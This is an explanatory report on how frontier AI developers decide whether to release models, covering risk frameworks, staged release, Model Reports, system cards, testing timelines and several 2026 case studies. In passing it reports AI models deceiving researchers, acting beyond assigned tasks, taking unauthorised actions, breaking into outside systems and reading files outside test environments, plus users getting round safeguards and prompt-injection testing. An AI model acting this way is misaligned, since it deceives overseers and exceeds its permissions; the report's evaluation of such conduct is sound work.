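The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little, because graders often had to choose between scores 25 points apart. The breakdown by area is more informative. OpenAI scored 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that contains the acceptance criteria, against Anthropic's 21%. Anthropic made up the difference mainly on governance, where it scored 49% against OpenAI's 35%.

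Most companies described fairly well how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for these protocols. They were much worse at specifying what results would stop a release. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none scored above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse.

The study also helps explain an apparent conflict with METR's count, in which nine of twelve companies had conditions for halting a deployment. A company can set such a condition without committing to halt when it is met. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when its safeguards fell short.

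The study grades companies on their published frameworks, so a company could score well while ignoring its promises, or score badly because it manages risks carefully but publishes little about it. The study also gives credit for having a threshold without testing whether the threshold is strict enough. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. These problems do not undermine the finding about missing numbers, which anyone can check in the frameworks.

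### The options between yes and no

A developer has at least five options once it has the results:

- **Full release** suits a model that stays below the limits after the safety margin, or whose safeguards clearly meet their targets.
- **Release with stronger safeguards** suits a risk that the developer can reduce by filtering requests, removing a feature or checking who the users are. The developer has to test the new version before relying on it.
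- **Staged release** suits a model that is useful to a group the developer can vet, or whose remaining risks will show up only in real use. The developer should decide in advance what evidence will allow wider access.
- **Internal use only** keeps the model from customers, but the company still faces the risks of theft, misuse by staff and unauthorised actions by the model.
- **Cancellation** suits a fault that the developer cannot fix or contain at a reasonable cost. It may still be able to reuse the data, code and lessons in a later model.

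A company can make different choices for different parts of a product. For example, a company testing a companion chatbot for teenagers might find that it handles single conversations well but gives worse advice when it remembers what a user has confided over several weeks. The company could release the chatbot without memory and keep testing that feature. A company that considers only whether to launch the whole product would probably overlook this option.

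Internal use needs a separate decision, because a strong model can help build a stronger one before outsiders have seen either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which is long enough to repeat some automated tests but shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

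### Giving defenders a head start

The case for staged release is strongest in cybersecurity, where the same model can help a software company repair a flaw and help a criminal exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long defenders should have exclusive access to a new model.

In their model, a developer first chooses the length of the head start. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender must find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week until users have installed the patch. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what it repairs. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on which AI model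 the player has.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 31% and of turning it into an exploit at 26%. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 the figures are 22% and 14%. A step with a 26% chance of success takes 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.8 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving aside attackers who study the patch, gives these average times:

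| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both the attacker and the defender the better AI model speeds up both, but it doubles the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full model, giving the defender a head start also works better than an embargo that keeps the new AI model from both sides, because the embargo leaves the defender with the old tools.

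The developer's best choice balances what defenders gain from a head start against what is lost by delaying general release. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best choice was a 24-week head start, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. When the researchers varied the success rates at random to reflect their uncertainty, a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on which pair of successive models they compared.

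The figure of 168 days is much weaker than the general finding. With one flaw instead of two, the median head start for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks (84 days). The success rates came from five AI "experts", all of them GPT-5.1 playing different roles. They are likely to share blind spots, so the spread of their answers may understate the real uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which a head start of intermediate length was the best policy. A higher cost would shorten the best head start.

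The model also leaves out rival developers. It assumes that the attacker stays a generation behind until the head start ends, but Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor released an equally capable AI model after three months, attackers would catch up while the first developer was still holding back. The model also assumes that the defender gets access immediately and never leaks it. In practice, a large browser maker is more likely to be among the first partners than a small hospital that runs old software. The model's conclusion about the order of access is therefore sounder than its exact timing. The argument applies poorly to biological weapons, because a population can't be protected in nine weeks the way software can be patched.

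### Mythos Preview: partners first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It did so because the model was skilled at discovering and exploiting software flaws. Landolt and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Before the public could use the model, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

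The restriction looks like Anthropic's own choice. No American law set a level of cyber capability above which the company had to restrict a model. Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary review window, came two months later, and in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. However, the EU Code would have required Anthropic to judge the risk acceptable before a general release in Europe.

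Safety may not have been the only reason. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that cost was also blocking the release. Anthropic had described the model as "very expensive" to run and was working to make it more efficient before a general release. A company in that position gives up less revenue by waiting. Whatever the reasons for waiting, Mozilla's results show that the head start was valuable.

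Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. He was probably counting from February, when internal use began, because by June the public could use Claude Fable 5, a closely related model with more safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious roll-out was justified, but reports that users apparently got round the safeguards shortly after the release. The US government then restricted the model for a time. The head start gave some defenders time to repair their software, but Anthropic still lacked safeguards that could withstand public use.

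### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before launch

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The public account comes from newspapers rather than from a published assessment. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet safety standards.

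Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a test result stopping a release. The fault also directly affected what the model was built to do. A customer gains little from an agent that works alone if they have to check every step, and those checks are unreliable if the agent deceives its supervisors. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if it cared only about its customers.

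No government is known to have ordered the cancellation. But OpenAI had signed the EU Code, so it could not properly have released the model in Europe after judging its risks unacceptable. Under OpenAI's own framework, the decision was up to the company's leadership. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was without knowing which criterion the model failed, by how much, and whether OpenAI tried to add safeguards first.

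OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, a reader would need the results of the same tests on both models.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a delay to training. Johnson wrongly presents it as a six-week delay to the release of a finished model, but the model did not exist yet, so nobody could have assessed it.

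Amodei said the aim of the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that no test result or incident had prompted it. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve alignment and protect its models' weights from theft, and would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. No law required these measures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards the legislation he wants.

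Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had earlier stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

The November essay also disclosed two decisions to hold back or restrict models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The essay would have been more useful as evidence if it had given the standard for the classifiers as a number.

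By 5 December there was no later release to judge. In January, the conditions Anthropic set for starting and the security and alignment results that satisfied it could help show whether the six weeks achieved anything.

### Safety decision or marketing?

Critics often suspect that such announcements are advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. Anthropic had been public for 11 days when it announced the training delay. Its shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%. It was also under pressure from safety researchers, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public.

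The rise in the share price is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive for the delay. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption spread over the same weekend, so some investors may have bought for that reason. Even if the delay caused the whole rise, Anthropic could not have been sure of it in advance.

Amodei's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", depends on good conduct bringing commercial benefits. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, so that rivals would copy it. On this view, publicity helps safety measures spread. A company can therefore benefit from an announcement and still mean it, and outsiders will learn more from what a company gives up by its decision than from guessing whether it is sincere.

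That loss is real but hard to measure. If American developers are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. But a developer can use idle chips for other research or to serve customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the training run would have started on time anyway. The embedded evaluators could check this if Anthropic let them publish the original schedule.

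OpenAI's cancellation looks least like marketing. The reports described a product that lied to its makers, and the company lost a launch planned for the following month. The loss was smaller than it sounds, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and still had a new model to sell. The news was also out by the morning of 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House Accord, and OpenAI may have welcomed an example of the better controls it was about to promise. The Mythos restriction falls in between. Anthropic gave up months of general sales, but the model was expensive to run, and Anthropic gained a reputation for having the most capable cyber model.

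### When the decision came first

A developer can complete every step of an assessment after it has decided to launch. The most telling sign of this is a criterion that changes once the results are known. xAI's draft framework from February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who record this sequence, also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. xAI may have concluded that the draft thresholds were badly chosen, but the order of events is good reason to ask for an explanation.

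If a company signs launch contracts or books advertising before the main tests begin, acting on a bad result becomes much more expensive. Planning a release date is normal because engineers and customers need one, but it matters whether the plan included time to fix a serious fault and whether anyone had the authority to move the date.

The written reasoning can also suggest that the company had decided to release before the assessment. If the assessment considers only full release, the company probably did not weigh it against restricting the model or holding it back. Another warning sign is a safety margin that the company applies when results are comfortable but drops when they are close to the limit. A third is a safeguard that the company counts as already working when it has only promised to build it after launch. A reviewer can ask the team which result would have led it to delay,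 and check whether it recorded that answer before the tests.

The same checks apply to a decision to hold back. A company might withhold a model because it costs too much to run or performs worse than a rival's, and give safety as the reason. If so, the record will probably contain no failed criterion and no safety condition for a later release. The company may release the model once it is cheaper to run, with much the same safeguards as before.

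## Writing and publishing the assessment

A developer that decides to release a model has to explain that decision to outsiders. Regulators can see confidential details, while customers, researchers and journalists see only what the company publishes. The most complete template is the Model Report, which signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. It is also a useful outline for companies that don't have to write one.

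### What goes into a Model Report

Samwald and colleagues list the contents in detail. A signatory has to provide:

- a description of the model, including how the company trained it, how it differs from the company's other models, which versions exist, how it should behave and what its system prompt is;
- the reasons for proceeding, with the safety margins and an account of how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it;
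- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all test results that help explain the model's systemic risks, with the methods, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limits;
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator;
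- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including how future versions may differ and what new safeguards they will have.

The conditions can easily be too vague to check, as in "We will reassess if the risk increases." Suppose the company behind the invented companion chatbot for teenagers releases it without memory. The company could write that the assessment's conclusion holds only while the chatbot cannot recall earlier conversations and the age check stops at least 95% of younger children. An engineer who later wants to switch on memory can then see that the assessment doesn't cover that change.

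The samples help the AI Office judge whether a test measured what the developer thinks it measured. Because they are random, the developer cannot pick flattering ones. If 30% of runs failed because a tool crashed, five samples would have an 83% chance of including at least one failed run. If the fault affected 1% of runs, the chance would be about 5%, and raising it to 95% would take 299 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also include any run that materially shaped its understanding of a risk.

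Signatories also compare the risk from the model with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. A large gap means the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards, so a reader should examine the safeguard tests most closely.

### Deadlines, delays and updates

The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. Smaller companies may give less detail.

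A signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training technique. The interim report does not have to include the test results or samples. The AI Office could therefore wait about three weeks after receiving the signatory's reasons to see most of the evidence, while the public is already using the model.

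A company can have reason to update its report because of outside developments, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, other developers of similar models plausibly had reason to revisit their reports.

If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers receive the change. After an unexpected event, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report and must send it within five business days of confirming the update internally. The company decides when to confirm the update, so the five-day limit does little to prevent a slow response.

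A signatory must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if nothing relevant has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes. The signatory must keep its detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

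### What each reader can check

A system card has no fixed format. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), government safety institutes recommend stating each test's purpose, method, exact configuration and uncertainty.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report that gives at least the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also include their risk summaries and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can put all of this in its system card instead of publishing a separate report.

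| | Model Report | System card | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | EU AI Office | Customers, researchers and journalists | The public in California |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | None, unless it doubles as a legal report | Release |
| What the reader can check | Whether sample runs support the scores | Whether the argument is consistent, and some scores on public tests | Whether the required items are there |
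| What the reader cannot easily check | Whether the company left out an awkward risk or result | Private tests, and tests of versions without safeguards | The results behind the summaries |

An outsider who reruns a public test usually has access only to the released version, so their score may be lower than the one the developer reported just because a filter blocked some of the questions.

Few customers will read a 200-page card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra is shorter and states near the top that Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

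### The STREAM reporting standard

System cards vary so much that readers struggle to compare them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common checklist for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat behind each test, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the model's scores, comparison with people, and interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum standard for partial credit and a higher one for full credit. For example, a report that gives a score with its margin of error meets the minimum for one criterion, but it must also give the number of runs for full credit.

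One STREAM criterion is that a developer report how long safety staff had to consider the results before release. A general statement earns partial credit, and a rough figure or a set of dates earns full credit. In an invented example, the tests end by 23 December, the team discusses them from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of a hurried approach. But a developer that reports giving its staff two days would still earn full credit, because STREAM grades the reporting and leaves readers to judge the work.

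Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They graded each benchmark separately and counted the criteria that a report met at least partially:

- OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another.
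- Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark.
- Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

Seven of the criteria were not met by any report. None gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or named a specific result that would have changed its conclusion.

Details like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report therefore did not see that o3 had improved on o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after the report.

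Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so their grades are a baseline for judging later reports. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had generally become more detailed over time.

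### Checking a system card from September 2026

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two models share the same weights. Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users.

| Question | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Which version did it test? | Mostly the final versions, with an earlier version without safeguards for some biology tests |
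| How did it draw out the model's ability? | Biology and chemistry red-teamers generally had extended thinking, web search and research tools |
| How did the model compare with people? | It scored 0.58 on a virology test, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| Did the company test the safeguards? | Yes; it found no evidence of a critical way around Fable's |
| What did outsiders find? | METR's results were consistent with a low risk from automated AI research; another tester saw Mythos read files outside its test environment |
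| Why release the model? | Anthropic judged the remaining risks low, partly because of its safeguards |

The card answers all six questions and includes several unfavourable findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins during cyber tests, and found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

Some of the statements are inconsistent. Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations in the risk section on the final snapshot (the final saved state of the model), but two pages later it says that several biology scores came from an earlier snapshot. The more specific statement is probably correct, but someone who read only the first would be misled. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another, which makes it harder to tell whether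 a low score means the model couldn't do the task or refused to.

The result on manipulation needs follow-up too. A version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but a reader should still ask whether Anthropic applied the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have required.

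The judgement on new kinds of weapon depends heavily on expert opinion. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few specialists needed to develop such weapons, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. An average would mean little with so few raters and such wide disagreement. Anthropic plotted the individual ratings.

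OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives a good example of reporting an outside test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also specifies that the tested version had its safeguards switched on. Readers need both the number of attempts and the version to judge whether 8.5% is reassuring.

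### Missing, late and thin reports

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish a model card for it until about three weeks later. The delay drew criticism because people were already using the model without a public account of its risks. Reed and colleagues graded a later version of the card, dated 27 June.

Leading developers now generally publish their assessments on the day of release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra that day, and Anthropic says it publishes one with each model. SB 53 also requires this of both companies and of Google. OpenAI described its safety preparations for Astra before the launch, but left more of the test details for the system card.

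A card that appears on time can still contain mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic corrected its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after two days, partly because some charts had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". Both companies list their corrections with dates, so readers can see whether a figure has changed since someone quoted it.

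Developers do not publish a report for every model. Reed and colleagues noted in 2025 that some companies had published none for their flagship models, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card. A model that stays in internal use may not get a card, because developers usually write cards for releases. Anthropic disclosed one such model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all of its models.

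Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews Anthropic's 186-page risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He credits the company with revealing a lot that it did not have to, but finds many of its claims about misalignment hard to evaluate from outside. He is also sceptical that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model, because the company overlooked its models' break-ins until it searched old test runs. The trust that can request an external review of the whole report had not done so, although METR reviewed the part on automated research.

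A report can also have a good reason for giving little detail. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic based part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had already assessed and which was at least as capable overall. This avoids repeating work, but any error in the first assessment carries over to the second. The card relied on a "very low" rating for Fable 5's alignment risk, and within weeks Anthropic had raised its overall rating to "low". Anyone relying on such a card has to check whether the developer has since changed its assessment of the earlier model.

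### Protecting secrets without hiding the evidence

Publishing an assessment can help attackers and rivals. Criminals could use a list of prompts that got past a filter, and competitors could learn from a detailed account of elicitation how to get more out of their own models.

However, most of the details a reader needs would help an attacker very little. These include the version tested, the number of runs, the margin of error, the human comparison and the time staff had to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues add that a developer can publish a sample question with the name of the pathogen removed. Publishing one question also reveals far less of a private test to future models than publishing the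 whole set.

The rules allow the public version to omit parts of the full one. Under the EU Code, the public summary of a Model Report can leave out details that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. California lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

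Some secrets also need protection for only a limited time. A developer that learns of a way around a filter can withhold the details until it has fixed the filter, then publish them. Similarly, when outside researchers test a model after release, a signatory to the Code normally cannot block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

A company can reasonably keep its training methods secret for commercial reasons, but secrecy is harder to accept when it covers the evidence for a safety claim. If the company hides how it tested the model, the public can't judge whether the results mean anything. If a third party vouches for the hidden material, the report should name that party and state what it saw, what the developer asked it to check and whether it had any objections.

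## Estimating how much time assessment adds

A developer that spends four weeks testing a model does not necessarily release it four weeks later than it otherwise would have. If engineers are still building the product around the model during those weeks, the tests cost money but no time. An assessment delays a release only when it takes longer than the other work the launch needs, or when that work has to wait for its result. There are four main causes of delay:

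- **Testing.** The team needs time to prepare tests, run them and analyse the results.
- **Repairs.** After a bad result, the developer has to fix the fault and test the repaired version.
- **Waiting for an outsider.** Some launches cannot go ahead until somebody else responds. A data protection authority in the EU, for example, can take up to 14 weeks.
- **Legal uncertainty.** A developer that doesn't know what an authority will accept may wait for advice, or launch first in a country where the rules are clearer.

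An estimate should count repair time separately from testing time, because the fault would have been there without the test. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's wait for better misuse filters belong with repairs. A developer that released an untested model on time might have had to make the same repairs later, with customers already using it.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer's internal tests take 20 business days (28 calendar days), outside evaluators need the same time, and the developer gives the US government the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. If each group starts when the previous one finishes, the work takes 28 + 28 + 30 = 86 days. If all three start together, it takes 30 days, the length of the longest review. In that case, cutting the internal tests to 10 days would not bring the launch forward.

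Suppose the tests reveal a serious fault on day 30. The repair takes 14 days and the retest takes 28, so the total rises to 72 days. If the team had found the same fault on day 10, it would have finished on day 52.

The delay also depends on how much other work is left before launch. The last column is for a launch that needs 45 days of other preparation, such as building the app and setting up servers, which can happen during the tests.

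| Schedule | Length of assessment | Delay to a launch that needs 45 days anyway |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, no fault | 86 days | 41 days |
| All at once, no fault | 30 days | None |
| All at once, fault found on day 30 | 72 days | 27 days |
| All at once, fault found on day 10 | 52 days | 7 days |

If all the assessments start together, every group needs a nearly final version of the model on the first day, along with enough staff and chips. If the internal team then finds a fault on day 10, the external testers have spent ten days on a version that will not be released. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap automated tests first and bring in everyone else once the model has passed them.

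The schedule also assumes that the government does not ask for a new 30-day window after the repair. If it did, the assessment would take 30 + 14 + 30 = 74 days instead of 72. The difference is small here but would grow with every further repair. Because the framework for the government's review is unpublished, a developer has to ask whether a repair would start a new window.

If there is a one-in-four chance of a late fault, the parallel schedule takes an average of 30 + 0.25 × 42 = 40.5 days. Any single launch in this example would take either 30 or 72 days, so a manager should plan for both dates rather than promise customers the average.

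### How long testing has taken

Newspapers reported in 2024 and 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing for some models from months to days. Published records of outside testing also show some very short periods in those years. The Substack writer miclchen collected these records from system cards and evaluators' reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude for the research and checking a sample by hand. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, but METR had six days to test o1-preview in September 2024.

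| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
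| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of these periods are well below the 20 business days in the EU Code. The sample may be unrepresentative, since it omits tests of undisclosed length. A short test by one outsider does not prove that the developer's own tests were short. Outside red-teamers worked on various versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. The final round could still have been hurried, because the early versions were not the one that OpenAI released.

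Giving outside testers very short access to a model can reduce the evidence they produce instead of delaying the release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

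The interval between finishing a model and releasing it is harder to measure, because developers rarely publish the date they finished and often keep training a model while others test it. Counting from the date an outsider first received a version gives a minimum, which is 28 days for GPT-5 and 11 for Opus 4.5. The true intervals can be much longer. In Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), the head of a software company says he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months" before its release in July. He may have started with an early version, but the model evidently existed in usable form long before the public got it.

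These records do not show that the long periods delayed any release. A developer may spend months making a model cheaper to run, and testers can work during that time without delaying the release. To measure any delay, an outsider would need to know when everything else was ready for launch.

### Late launches in Europe

Another way to look for delays is to compare launch dates across countries. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

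The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, though they probably counted a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. They tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text models. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its own more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied. Part of the delay therefore came from legal uncertainty, which clearer guidance can reduce without weakening the law.

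Nine cases had other main causes, including a shortage of computing power, missing language support and products that were not ready. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. That result is weak evidence about the Act's effect today, because its rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the data and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

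The EU's longest wait for a model that was top-ranked at the time was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface on the day it launched in the US, so a danger in the model itself is unlikely to explain the delay. About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, the highest rate of any company.

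Competition law can also keep a product out of Europe. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Apple withheld Siri AI because the Digital Markets Act would have forced it to give rival agents the same access to data. Attributing this delay to safety testing rules would be a mistake.

GovAI found no delays in bringing publicly released models to the EU or the UK during the first five months of 2026. It did find several models that were available only to selected organisations, and it suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes a later example, Claude Mythos 5.1, which only selected US organisations could use at first.

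### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

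The government cited national security authorities, but its letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

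Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones could find the flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the Amazon method gave an attacker nothing new. But most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. The government did not publish the order or its own evidence.

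The legal basis is also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. It has often done so for chip sales to China, but a ban on all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented. Some observers suspected the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* links that designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of Claude.

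The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days, and the public had lost access for 19, after three days of use.

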